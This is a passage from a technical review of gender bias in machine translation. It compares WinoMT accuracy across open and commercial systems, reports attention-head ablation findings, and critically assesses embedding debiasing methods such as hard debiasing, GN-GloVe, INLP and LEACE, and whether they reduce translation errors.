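Manna and colleagues first tested three open encoder-decoder systems, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. In March 2026, they extended the work to three decoder-only language models. Llama2 is a general-purpose model, TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on translation instructions. All three have the same architecture and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), so differences between them should come from their training.

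They also measured what they call prior bias by replacing the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" or "them" and counting how often the occupation was translated as masculine. They ignored translations in which the program could not detect a gender.

The table gives accuracy by occupation and pronoun. For example, the third column shows how often the Italian translation correctly used the feminine form for a woman in a stereotypically male job.

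| Model | Male-typed job, "he" | Male-typed job, "she" | Female-typed job, "he" | Female-typed job, "she" | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 9.2% | 59.1% | 34.1% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4% | 24.2% | 70.4% | 62.5% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 92.2% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama2 | 90.2% | 9.9% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
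| TowerBase | 88.5% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 40.9% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Llama2 and TowerBase did worse than random guessing on minimal pairs because they usually gave the occupation the same gender in both sentences of a pair. For male-typed jobs, the pronoun made almost no difference to Llama2's translations. It used a feminine form in 9.9% of the sentences with "she" and in at most 9.8% of those with "he", where 90.2% of its translations were masculine. The older mBART had the highest minimal pair accuracy of the six systems, so the newer design gave no advantage here.

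The breakdown suggests that the masculine default was often stronger than the stereotype, although the 2025 paper describes such errors as a preference for the stereotypical interpretation. Every model except TowerInstruct translated the gender of female-typed jobs correctly more often with "he" than with "she", which is the opposite of what would happen if stereotypes dominated. Stereotypes still had an effect, because the models were much more likely to use feminine forms in Italian for women in female-typed jobs than for women in male-typed jobs.

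The stereotype and the masculine default also help to explain which pairs the models got right. All three encoder-decoder systems translated both the male and the female librarian correctly, but none made the mechanic feminine when the pronoun was "she". The stereotype and the default favour different genders for a librarian, so the pronoun can decide between them, but both favour the masculine for a mechanic, so the pronoun has to outweigh both. Female-typed jobs made up 82.3% of the pairs that OPUS-MT got right, compared with about half for TowerInstruct.

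Training on instructions made the largest difference. On the full WinoMT set, accuracy for women rose from 23.3% in Llama2 to 52.0% in TowerInstruct, while accuracy for men fell from 80.8% to 72.9%. The gain for women therefore came partly from using feminine forms in place of masculine ones, sometimes wrongly. The fall for men may also be partly due to the scoring, which counts a translation as wrong when the program detects no gender. This happened in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations and 9.4% of Llama2's.

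The overall accuracy scores match what one would get by counting all 240 sentences with neutral pronouns as errors. If they were counted that way, even a system that followed every "he" and "she" would score only about 94%.

The high share of masculine translations for "they" partly reflects the same grammatical convention as in Spanish and French, but that convention does not explain masculine translations of sentences with "she".

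### A follow-up in four languages

Seven-billion-parameter open models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Llama2 dates from 2023. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) added newer models with 9 billion parameters in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*. Gemma2 is a general-purpose model, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are versions of it trained further for translation.

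| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 73–78% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89–93% |

The four language columns give minimal pair accuracy. TowerPlus did far better than any model in the March study, getting both versions right in 87.0% of the Spanish pairs. Italian was harder for every model trained for translation, but TowerPlus still reached 64.3%.

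The March paper had concluded that instruction tuning both improved the use of pronouns and weakened the masculine default. TowerPlus used pronouns best but had the strongest masculine default of all, stronger than that of the Gemma2 model it is based on. A system can therefore translate "she" correctly most of the time and still make almost everybody masculine when the pronoun is "they". This fits the earlier finding by Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos that accuracy with a gender cue and appropriate uncertainty without one are separate requirements.

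### How the pronoun reaches the noun

An attention layer has several heads, and each calculates its own weights for how much one position draws on another. In the March study, Manna and colleagues measured how much weight each head gave to the pronoun as the model produced the Italian article and noun for the occupation. They used only pairs that the model had translated correctly.

A few attention heads in the middle layers gave more weight to feminine pronouns than to masculine ones. When the models wrote the noun for the person the pronoun described, one of these heads gave the feminine pronoun an average weight of 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The same head gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04 when the models wrote the noun for the other person in the sentence.

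Attention to the pronoun rose most between Llama2 and TowerBase, but TowerBase translated the pairs no better than Llama2. More attention was evidently not enough to produce the right gender. The researchers called their evidence "correlational rather than causal", since an attention head can give a word a large weight without affecting the output.

The November study tested the causal question by switching off attention heads. The researchers ranked the heads by how much weight they gave the pronoun, set the output of the top few to zero, and checked whether the model now preferred the article of the wrong gender. They again used only pairs the model had got right.

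In Italian, switching off four of TowerInstruct's 1,024 attention heads reversed the preferred gender in 74.3% of the feminine cases but only 9.5% of the masculine ones. In TowerPlus, switching off seven heads reversed 27.2% of the feminine cases and 0.6% of the masculine ones. French and Spanish showed the same asymmetry. Switching off up to 20 randomly chosen heads left the probabilities largely unchanged, so general damage to the model does not explain the effect.

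This is causal evidence that these heads help the models write feminine forms. The researchers interpret the heads' role as a correction mechanism, in which information from "she" overrides a masculine default. The low figures for masculine cases support this. Between 44% and 58% of the Italian pairs that these models got right involved female-typed jobs. If the models fell back on the stereotype when they lost the pronoun's information, many men in those jobs would have been translated as women, but few were. Stereotypes still had some effect, since the gender generally reversed more often when the correct form went against the stereotype.

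The model may also pass on information about masculine pronouns through routes that the experiment left intact, which would also produce few reversals. The study did not establish where the masculine default comes from, but it does show that changing the attention layers can cause a gender error while the embedding tables stay the same. A wrong gender in the output is therefore not in itself evidence of a faulty embedding.

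### Commercial systems

Few results exist for the newest commercial models on sentences with a gender cue. Murillo and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on translation from Basque, but only with sentences that had no gender cue.

In the closest comparison, *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, Xu and Mendes (2026) took 120 WinoMT sentences in which the stated gender goes against the stereotype, half about men and half about women, and checked the European Portuguese translations by hand. Google Translate gave the correct gender in 67.5% of them, DeepL in 58.3%, ChatGPT-4o in 55% and DeepSeek-V3 in 51.7%. These figures are not comparable with overall WinoMT scores, which also cover easier sentences, and 120 sentences are too few to reliably rank the systems with the closest scores.

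The models made different kinds of errors. DeepSeek-V3 used the masculine for 75% of the people, which suggests a strong masculine default. ChatGPT-4o used it for about 47%, close to the correct 50%, so it must have given men feminine forms about as often as it gave women masculine ones. These errors look like the result of stereotypes. If Xu and Mendes had only counted masculine and feminine forms, ChatGPT-4o would have seemed almost unbiased.

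DeepSeek-V3 also showed the pattern from the Spanish baker example on a larger scale. Its translations kept the pronoun's gender in 96.7% of the sentences but gave the occupation the right gender in only about half. A system can translate "she" as "ela" without identifying whom the pronoun refers to, but it has to identify that person to choose the feminine noun.

In a more recent example, from the November study by Manna and colleagues, ChatGPT still translated "the housekeeper" into Italian as "la governante" in July 2026, whether the pronoun was "she" or "he". One pair of sentences is little evidence of how common the error is. Also, "governante" with a masculine article normally means a ruler, so a correct translation of the "he" sentence would need a different noun. The example is therefore weaker evidence of a stereotype than a pair such as "bibliotecaria" and "bibliotecario" would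 be.

### Names and natural sentences

WinoMT's sentences are artificial, and some can be read in two ways. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" could grammatically refer to either person. A system that links the pronoun to the wrong person will make an error even if it does not associate developers with either gender.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models* (Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica, 2026) tested versions of OPUS-MT and mBART on sentences with only one person, such as "Anne is a ..." and "Tom is a ...", with 81 occupations. Across these versions, the gender was correct in about 40% of the sentences about Anne and about 94% of those about Tom. Confusion between two people cannot explain this gap. But a first name is a weaker cue than a pronoun, and Ukrainian uses the masculine as the default for job titles,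 so convention may account for some of the difference.

In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) used more natural text, annotating sentences from TED talks and their Italian translations by mBART and TowerInstruct. They report that the systems systematically overused the masculine and used the feminine inconsistently. Their rules for what counts as a gender cue are stricter than the Ukrainian study's, since they generally don't accept a name alone as sufficient evidence.

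### The cost of correcting the errors

An error rate does not measure how much trouble the errors cause. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) asked 88 people to correct Google Translate output, to simulate someone who needs a text about themselves translated. Most were professional translators, and one group was made up of high-school students.

Each sample had 250 English sentences, and only one sample included a gender cue in the English. For each translation, one participant made the person a woman and another made the person a man. Both also fixed any other essential errors. Each participant did both kinds of editing, on different sentences. This meant that differences between the feminine and masculine totals came from the gender and not from the sentences or the editors.

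| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Extra time | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, with a cue | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 36% | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speaker's gender unstated | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 76% | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, no cue | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 178% | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, no cue | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 81% | 242 | 93 |
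| German, no cue | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 334% | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, no cue (students) | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 330% | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long to correct as the masculine ones. They also needed about 3.2 times as much editing, according to the averages in the paper's results, though its summary says four times. A gender cue in the English reduced the difference considerably, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer to correct. The gap was wider for students than for professionals because the students concentrated on gender and left most other problems uncorrected.

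Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of having a professional correct about 5,600 words of Italian. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the feminine version costs about €203 and the masculine one €177. If the price depends only on length, both cost €177, but the translator does more work on the feminine version.

The sentences were chosen because they all require a choice of gender, so the difference would be smaller in texts that mention people less often. The participants also knew which gender to use and were looking for mistakes. In ordinary use, someone who does not know the target language could send out a translation with the wrong gender without noticing.

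Automatic scores reflected this effort poorly. The gender gap in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, correlated only weakly with the gaps in editing (−0.19) and time (−0.18) for the same sentences. The study did not include WinoMT accuracy or minimal pair accuracy, so it remains unclear whether a system that does better on those tests also saves women a corresponding amount of work.

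## Does altering the embeddings correct the translations?

If stereotyped embeddings cause gender errors, then weakening those stereotypes should reduce the errors. Testing this gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because researchers change one part of the system and see how its translations change. The result is informative only if the method really removes the association and the change persists in the finished system, and either condition can fail.

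### Hard debiasing

The best-known method is hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced together with the gender direction. Its first step, neutralizing, applies to words such as "nurse" that have no gender by definition. If g is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, the method subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along g and stretches the rest back to a length of 1:

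new w = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

The second step, equalizing, gives paired words such as "she" and "he" opposite positions along the gender direction and makes their vectors otherwise identical. The table shows both steps for invented two-number vectors. The first number is the position along the gender direction (positive for feminine), and the second represents everything else.

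| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) |
| she | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.47, 0.88) |
| he | (−0.28, 0.96) | (−0.47, 0.88) |

Before the change, the cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.94 with "she" and 0.84 with "he". Afterwards it is 0.88 with both.

Any measure that compares neutralized words with equalized pairs will therefore show no bias. If the attribute lists in WEAT consisted of such pairs, every neutralized occupation would have an association of exactly zero. Neutralizing and equalizing guarantee this result, so it is not evidence that the stereotype has gone.

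Equalizing can also remove useful distinctions, such as the verb sense of "grandfather", which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that reduces the differences between paired words without eliminating them.

### GN-GloVe

Hard debiasing alters finished vectors. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, instead changed how GloVe learns them. Their version, GN-GloVe, reserves the last number in each vector for gender. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

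total = GloVe error + 0.8 × separation term + 0.8 × neutrality term

The separation term pushes masculine words such as "waiter" and feminine words such as "waitress" apart on the last number of the embedding. For words that are not gendered by definition, the neutrality term penalizes any lean along the gender direction in the remaining numbers. Anyone who wants a neutral embedding can then delete the last number.

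GN-GloVe removes less gender than hard debiasing by the usual measure, which is the average size of an occupation's component along the line from "he" to "she". That average was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe was better at separating gender by definition from gender by stereotype. In a test of which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", it selected a pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" over one such as "doctor" and "nurse" 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the hard-debiased version. Most of these questions used pairs that had guided GN-GloVe's training, and its score on 40 questions with new pairs was 75%.

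### Stereotyped words still cluster

Both methods target a word's position along the gender direction. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argues that this position indicates bias but does not account for all of it. After debiasing, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

A short calculation shows why. Suppose two words each have a component of 0.3 along the gender direction, which is large for an occupation, and a cosine similarity of 0.50. Neutralizing both words removes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from their dot product and then rescales the vectors. The new similarity is (0.50 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or 0.45, so the words are almost as close as before.

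Gonen and Goldberg tested how much of the original pattern remained. They first took the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words according to the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a program to divide them into two clusters. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Finally, they checked whether occupations that had leaned towards men still had mostly male-leaning neighbours.

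| Test | Original embedding | Hard-debiased | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between an occupation's lean and its neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two tests. The researchers also repeated the three gender tests from the original WEAT study, with first names in place of words such as "he" and "sister". All three stereotypes were still statistically significant in both debiased embeddings, although the one about science and the arts was only barely significant in the hard-debiased embedding (p = 0.047).

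Some of the clustering may have little to do with stereotypes. The most masculine words included "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", and the most feminine included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sew". A program could separate many of these words by topic, and a useful embedding would still keep "rookie" close to "teammates". Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about "footballer" and "football", which are both masculine but are also close because a footballer plays football. This objection applies less to the test with occupations, where the pattern also persisted.

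These results show that embeddings can score zero on the gender direction and still contain a good deal of stereotype. Hard debiasing could therefore fail to improve a translation system even if embeddings cause its errors.

### INLP and LEACE

Later methods remove more, because they learn what to remove from examples instead of relying on a short list of pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a simple two-way classification, each round has three steps:

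1. Train a linear classifier to tell masculine-leaning words from feminine-leaning ones.
2. Take the direction u that the classifier relies on, and subtract it from every vector x, giving x − (x · u) u.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

This method subtracts directions from the embeddings, as neutralizing does, but it uses many directions, all derived from data. In GloVe, 35 rounds of subtraction reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

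*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. Its starting point is a theorem: no linear classifier can beat guessing if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. When there are two groups, with averages m_f and m_m, the formula comes down to

new x = x − t(x) × (m_f − m_m)

where t(x) is a number calculated from x. Every vector moves parallel to the line between the two averages, just far enough for the averages to coincide. Of all the linear ways to achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a two-way concept it removes at most one direction, whereas INLP may remove dozens, along with whatever else those directions encode.

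The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Two groups can have the same average but differ in shape, so a non-linear classifier may be able to tell them apart, and the layers of a translation system are non-linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score may still rank members of the two groups better than chance, because the theorem concerns a classifier's average loss.

On the other hand, a system does not necessarily use everything that a classifier can recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to make the language model Llama-2-7B prefer words of the other gender by changing its internal state. One method, adding a fixed vector to the state, switched the preference in 92.6% of cases, but a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender 99.3% of the time. The traces that Gonen and Goldberg found might therefore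 be harmless in a translation system, but the only way to find out is to check its translations.

### A task where debiasing carried through

Zhao and colleagues found that changing a system's embeddings affected its behaviour, but they studied coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, rather than translation. They trained the same system with different embeddings and tested it on sentences from WinoBias, one of the two sources of WinoMT.

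| Embedding | Pro-stereotypical (F1) | Anti-stereotypical (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender number | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Hard debiasing roughly halved the gap, and performance on ordinary text hardly changed (66.5 before, 66.2 after). This is fairly direct evidence that embeddings can contribute to stereotyped behaviour. The gap narrowed because the system got better at sentences that contradict the stereotype and worse at those that fit it. The rest of the gap remained either because of the traces left in the vectors or because the system also learned the stereotype from its own training text.

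The result is relevant to translation because a translation system has to link "her" to "the doctor" before it can write "la doctora". But a coreference system only makes that link and does not translate the sentence.

### "Friend" in Spanish

In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) report what they describe as the first test of debiased embeddings in translation. They trained ten English-Spanish Transformers on 16.6 million sentence pairs. One learned its embeddings from scratch, as translation systems normally do. The other nine started from vectors they had prepared on the same corpus: ordinary GloVe, hard-debiased GloVe or GN-GloVe, placed in the encoder, the decoder or both.

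The test had about 1,000 sentences like "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." Only the occupation and the gender cue ("her", "him", "Mary" or "John") varied. After "her" or "Mary", the correct translation of "friend" is "amiga". The table also gives BLEU scores for translations of ordinary news text.

| Starting embeddings | Placement | "Amiga" after "her" | "Amiga" after "Mary" | BLEU |
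|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 69.5% | 29.78 |
| GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% | 30.21 |
| GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% | 30.24 |
| GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% | 30.62 |
| Hard-debiased | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% | 30.16 |
| Hard-debiased | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% | 30.09 |
| Hard-debiased | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% | 29.95 |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% | 29.12 |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% | 30.13 |
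| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% | 30.74 |

After "him" and "John", all ten systems wrote "amigo" at least 99.9% of the time.

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà conclude that debiased embeddings reduce the original system's bias while preserving or slightly improving translation quality. They cite a gain of 30 percentage points over the system without prepared embeddings, and of more than 10 points over ordinary GloVe. These figures match only the "Mary" column, where hard-debiased vectors in both places reached 100%.

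The "her" column gives little support to this conclusion. The system without prepared embeddings already wrote "amiga" 99.8% of the time, so there was almost nothing to correct. Debiasing raised the figure from 2.6% to 100% in the encoder, but only after ordinary GloVe had lowered it. In the decoder, the same debiasing method lowered the figure from 95.0% to 12.0%. If gender associations in the vectors explained the errors, removing them should not help in the encoder and do such damage in the decoder.

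Chance could plausibly explain at least some of these swings. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two runs with identical settings can produce different systems, and the paper reports only one run for each setting. The large number of test sentences does not compensate for this, because they all follow one pattern. A system that happens to learn "amigo" for that pattern will repeat the error almost every time, which may be why so many scores are close to 0% or 100%.

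Training also continued to update the prepared vectors, so a system could relearn a gender association that the researchers had removed. The experiment therefore compares different starting points more than it compares biased with unbiased embeddings.

"Friend" is also an odd word to test, because the stereotypes in question are about occupations. The paper gives ten translations of a sentence about a woman who is a refrigeration mechanic. Nine use the masculine "mecánico", and only the system with GN-GloVe in both places uses "mecánica". So a system can score 100% for "amiga" and still make the woman's job masculine. In one of the ten translations, the system with hard-debiased vectors in the encoder wrote "mi amigo" after "her", which is hard to reconcile with its reported score of 100.0% for "amiga".

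A debiased system had the highest BLEU score for translation quality (30.74), but ordinary GloVe in both places reached 30.62. Averaged over the three placements, ordinary GloVe scored 30.36, hard-debiased GloVe 30.07 and GN-GloVe 30.00. The improvement over the baseline of 29.78 seems to come from using pretrained embeddings, and debiasing them does not consistently raise the score further.

The experiment shows that the choice of starting embeddings can change the gender in a translation, but not that the gender associations in those embeddings cause the change.

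### Altering a system after training

A later experiment avoided the problem of relearning by altering an already trained system. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, Iluz and colleagues applied hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE to OPUS-MT's embedding tables and measured accuracy on WinoMT's 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences.

The researchers first had to decide which vectors to change. Debiasing methods work on whole words, but some of a translation system's tokens are only pieces of words. When the researchers changed the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, the translations became garbled. They then changed only the vectors for occupation words, either all of them or only those that the system stores as a single token.

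| Target language | Unaltered | All occupations | Single-token occupations | Occupations stored as one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.7% | 60.9% | 61.9% | 83% |
| Hebrew | 45.6% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 65% |
| Russian | 41.0% | 41.0% | 41.2% | 59% |

The best gains were 4.2 percentage points in German (the paper's text gives 3.7), 2.8 in Hebrew and 0.2 in Russian, or about 67, 44 and 3 sentences. Altering fewer words worked slightly better, and the researchers suggest that the pieces of a split word do not contain the same gender information as the whole word. They link the poor result in Russian to its many word endings, which leave fewer occupations as single tokens. Three languages are too few to establish this, and Hebrew gained much more than Russian although its share of single-token occupations is only slightly higher.

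The choice of embedding table mattered more. Over the three languages, the unaltered system had an average accuracy of 48.1%. The averages after each alteration were:

| Method | At the encoder's input | At the decoder's input | At the decoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 43.4% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| INLP | 43.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Hard debiasing | 49.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% |

LEACE produced the largest improvement (5.7 points) in the decoder but a loss of 4.7 points in the encoder. Hard debiasing helped only in the encoder. Iluz and colleagues suggest that INLP and LEACE work best at the end of the decoder because both methods are linear and no non-linear layers follow. They describe hard debiasing as "non-linear".

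This explanation is doubtful. The projection in hard debiasing is linear, as it is in INLP, and only the rescaling to unit length is non-linear. The explanation also does not fit the results for LEACE, which did equally well at the decoder's input, before any of the decoder's non-linear layers. The reason for the difference between the tables remains unclear.

LEACE and hard debiasing lowered BLEU only slightly, but INLP made the translations worse overall even as it improved gender accuracy. This fits how the methods work, since INLP removes more directions from the embeddings and the translation system was presumably using some of them.

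A manual check suggests that the improvement is real. The researchers examined the 184 of 1,584 Hebrew translations that changed after hard debiasing of single-token occupations in the encoder. The change corrected the gender of the person the pronoun refers to in 32% of the 184, introduced an error in 3%, and left that person's gender the same in 65%. The net gain is about 53 sentences, or 3.4% of the test set. Some of the remaining changes affected the other person in the sentence. In one case, an auditor whose gender the English doesn't specify changed from a man to a woman, which is neither a correction nor an error.

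This is the best evidence in translation that associations in the embedding tables cause some errors, because the researchers altered nothing else. The effect is small, however. With LEACE in the decoder, 46% of the anti-stereotypical sentences still had the wrong gender or none that the program could detect.

The figures also cover only anti-stereotypical sentences, where a system can improve by relying less on the stereotype even if it does not use the pronoun any better. Debiasing made Zhao and colleagues' coreference system less accurate on pro-stereotypical sentences, and the same could have happened here. Minimal pair accuracy, which requires both versions of a sentence to be right, would have revealed this. The significance tests pool results over several settings, so they do not show that a gain as small as the Russian one is more than chance.

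OPUS-MT may also be a system that debiased embeddings cannot help much. Manna and colleagues (2025) found that it responds to gender cues mainly through a single attention head in an early layer, while mBART and NLLB-200, which use pronouns better, rely on more heads. Weakening the link between "nurse" and women removes one influence on the translation, but it does not increase the influence of the pronoun.

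### Tracing the effect inside a language model

Debiasing experiments change an embedding and examine the output. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) instead asked which parts of a model transmit the effect of an occupation word on the choice of pronoun. They mainly studied GPT-2, an English language model, so their results apply only indirectly to translation.

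Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the relative change in this ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

To find out how much of this passes through a particular component, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence but set that component to the value it would have had for "man":

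indirect effect = (ratio for "nurse" with the component from "man") / (ratio for "nurse") − 1

The component accounts for much of the effect if the ratio moves a long way towards "he", and does not matter if the ratio hardly moves.

They applied this to individual neurons, the single numbers in each layer's vectors, using 2,873 sentences built from 169 occupations. The effects were strongest in the word embeddings and the first layer after them, with a smaller rise in the middle layers. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons reproduced the effect of changing all of them. The total effect almost disappeared in a model with random weights instead of trained ones, so it comes from training.

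This is weaker evidence than it looks that embeddings cause stereotyped output, because part of the effect is unavoidable. The model receives each word as an embedding, so replacing enough of the vector for "nurse" with the vector for "man" amounts to changing the word. "Man" is also masculine by definition. The intervention therefore measures how the model transmits gender in general, without isolating the stereotype in the vector for "nurse", which is what a debiasing method tries to do.

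The results for attention were different. The researchers used sentences that mentioned two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", then changed the pronoun and observed which continuation the model preferred. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, and 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as all 144 together. The location of gender bias therefore appears to depend on the task. Choosing a pronoun for a single nurse depends heavily on the embedding, while connecting a pronoun with one of two people, as WinoMT requires, depends on later layers as well.

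### Editing the later layers of a translation model

The most successful recent attempt to weaken stereotypes in a translation model did not change the embedding tables. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter language model that its developers had trained further for translation. They changed 11 of its middle and upper feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has mixed in the context.

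The researchers first gave the model unfinished translations of sentences about 219 occupations, such as "The nurse is there", so that it had to choose between the German articles "der" and "die". This showed how stereotypes affected the choice. They did the same with 13 pairs of words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "queen". They then used a version of LEACE to erase the signals tied to stereotypes from the layers' weights, while sparing those most closely tied to gender by definition.

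| Measure | German, before | German, after | Czech, before | Czech, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT stereotype gap | 30.5 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 18.0 |
| WinoMT masculine–feminine gap | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 14.6 |
| Stereotype gap in natural sentences | 7.8 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 4.5 |
| Translation quality (chrF) | 58.1 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 49.9 |

The stereotype gap on WinoMT fell by about a quarter in German and a third in Czech, and it also narrowed in natural sentences. Edits based on German examples reduced it in Czech and Russian too, so the model probably handles the stereotype partly the same way across languages. The edits also lowered chrF, a quality measure that compares the characters in a translation with those in a reference, by three to four points. A second quality measure fell by less than two points.

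The improvement shows that weakening the stereotype does not require changing the embedding tables. The tables may still contribute to it, since a later layer could be passing on an association that entered with the embedding. In that case, changing either the tables or the later layer would help.

The experiment also shows why erasing gender is risky in translation. The researchers applied the same method to Llama 2, an English language model, and found stereotypes spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions and gender that is part of a word's definition concentrated in a few. The two overlapped, and erasing about 99% of the stereotype signal also erased 54–69% of the signal for gender by definition, even though the method was designed to protect it. A translation system needs that kind of information to write "la doctora" when the English sentence contains "her".

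In Czech, the gap between masculine and feminine sentences grew from 2.1 to 14.6 points as the stereotype gap narrowed. With a gentler setting it grew only to 7.2 points, but the stereotype gap narrowed less. This may be because the model defaults to the masculine when it loses other information about gender, as the translation models did when Manna and colleagues switched off some of the models' attention heads. In GemmaX2, for example, removing 12 heads reversed the preferred gender in 49.6% of the feminine cases in Italian and 8.2% of the masculine ones.

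## Do association scores predict how a system behaves in use?

The experiments with debiased embeddings show that associations in the vectors can cause some translation errors. They do not show whether a score such as WEAT predicts how biased a system's output will be. The question matters in practice because WEAT is easy to compute, while building and testing a whole system takes far more resources. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers from January 2020 onwards that used WEAT or SEAT, its version for sentences.

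An association score might predict which occupations a system will make feminine, or which of several systems is more biased. Suppose two systems both associate nurses most strongly with women and mechanics least, but one writes "she" for half of all occupations and the other writes it only for nurses. Ranking the occupations by score would help predict the pronouns within each system, but not which system uses "he" more. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that vectors almost perfectly predicted Google's pronouns, they were comparing occupations within one system, whereas most later research compares systems.

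### Making embeddings more and less biased

To find out whether two measures rise and fall together, researchers need embeddings with a wide range of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore made embeddings more biased as well as less biased, using two methods:

- **Dataset balancing** changes the training corpus. To weaken a stereotype, the researchers removed some of the sentences that fit it, such as "She was a talented housekeeper". To strengthen it, they removed sentences that contradict it, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". They never removed as much as 5% of the data.
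- **Attract-Repel** changes finished vectors by moving some pairs of words closer together and others further apart. To weaken a stereotype, the researchers moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". To strengthen it, they did the reverse.

They did not use hard debiasing, which leaves stereotyped words clustered together, and they checked that their own methods did change the clusters.

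The researchers trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from short strings of letters, so that "childish" shares components with "child". They used the embeddings in systems for three tasks: English coreference resolution, English hate-speech detection and Spanish hate-speech detection. The vectors stayed fixed while each system learned its task, so the system could not restore an association that the researchers had removed. The system in Escudé Font and Costa-jussà's translation experiment could have done so.

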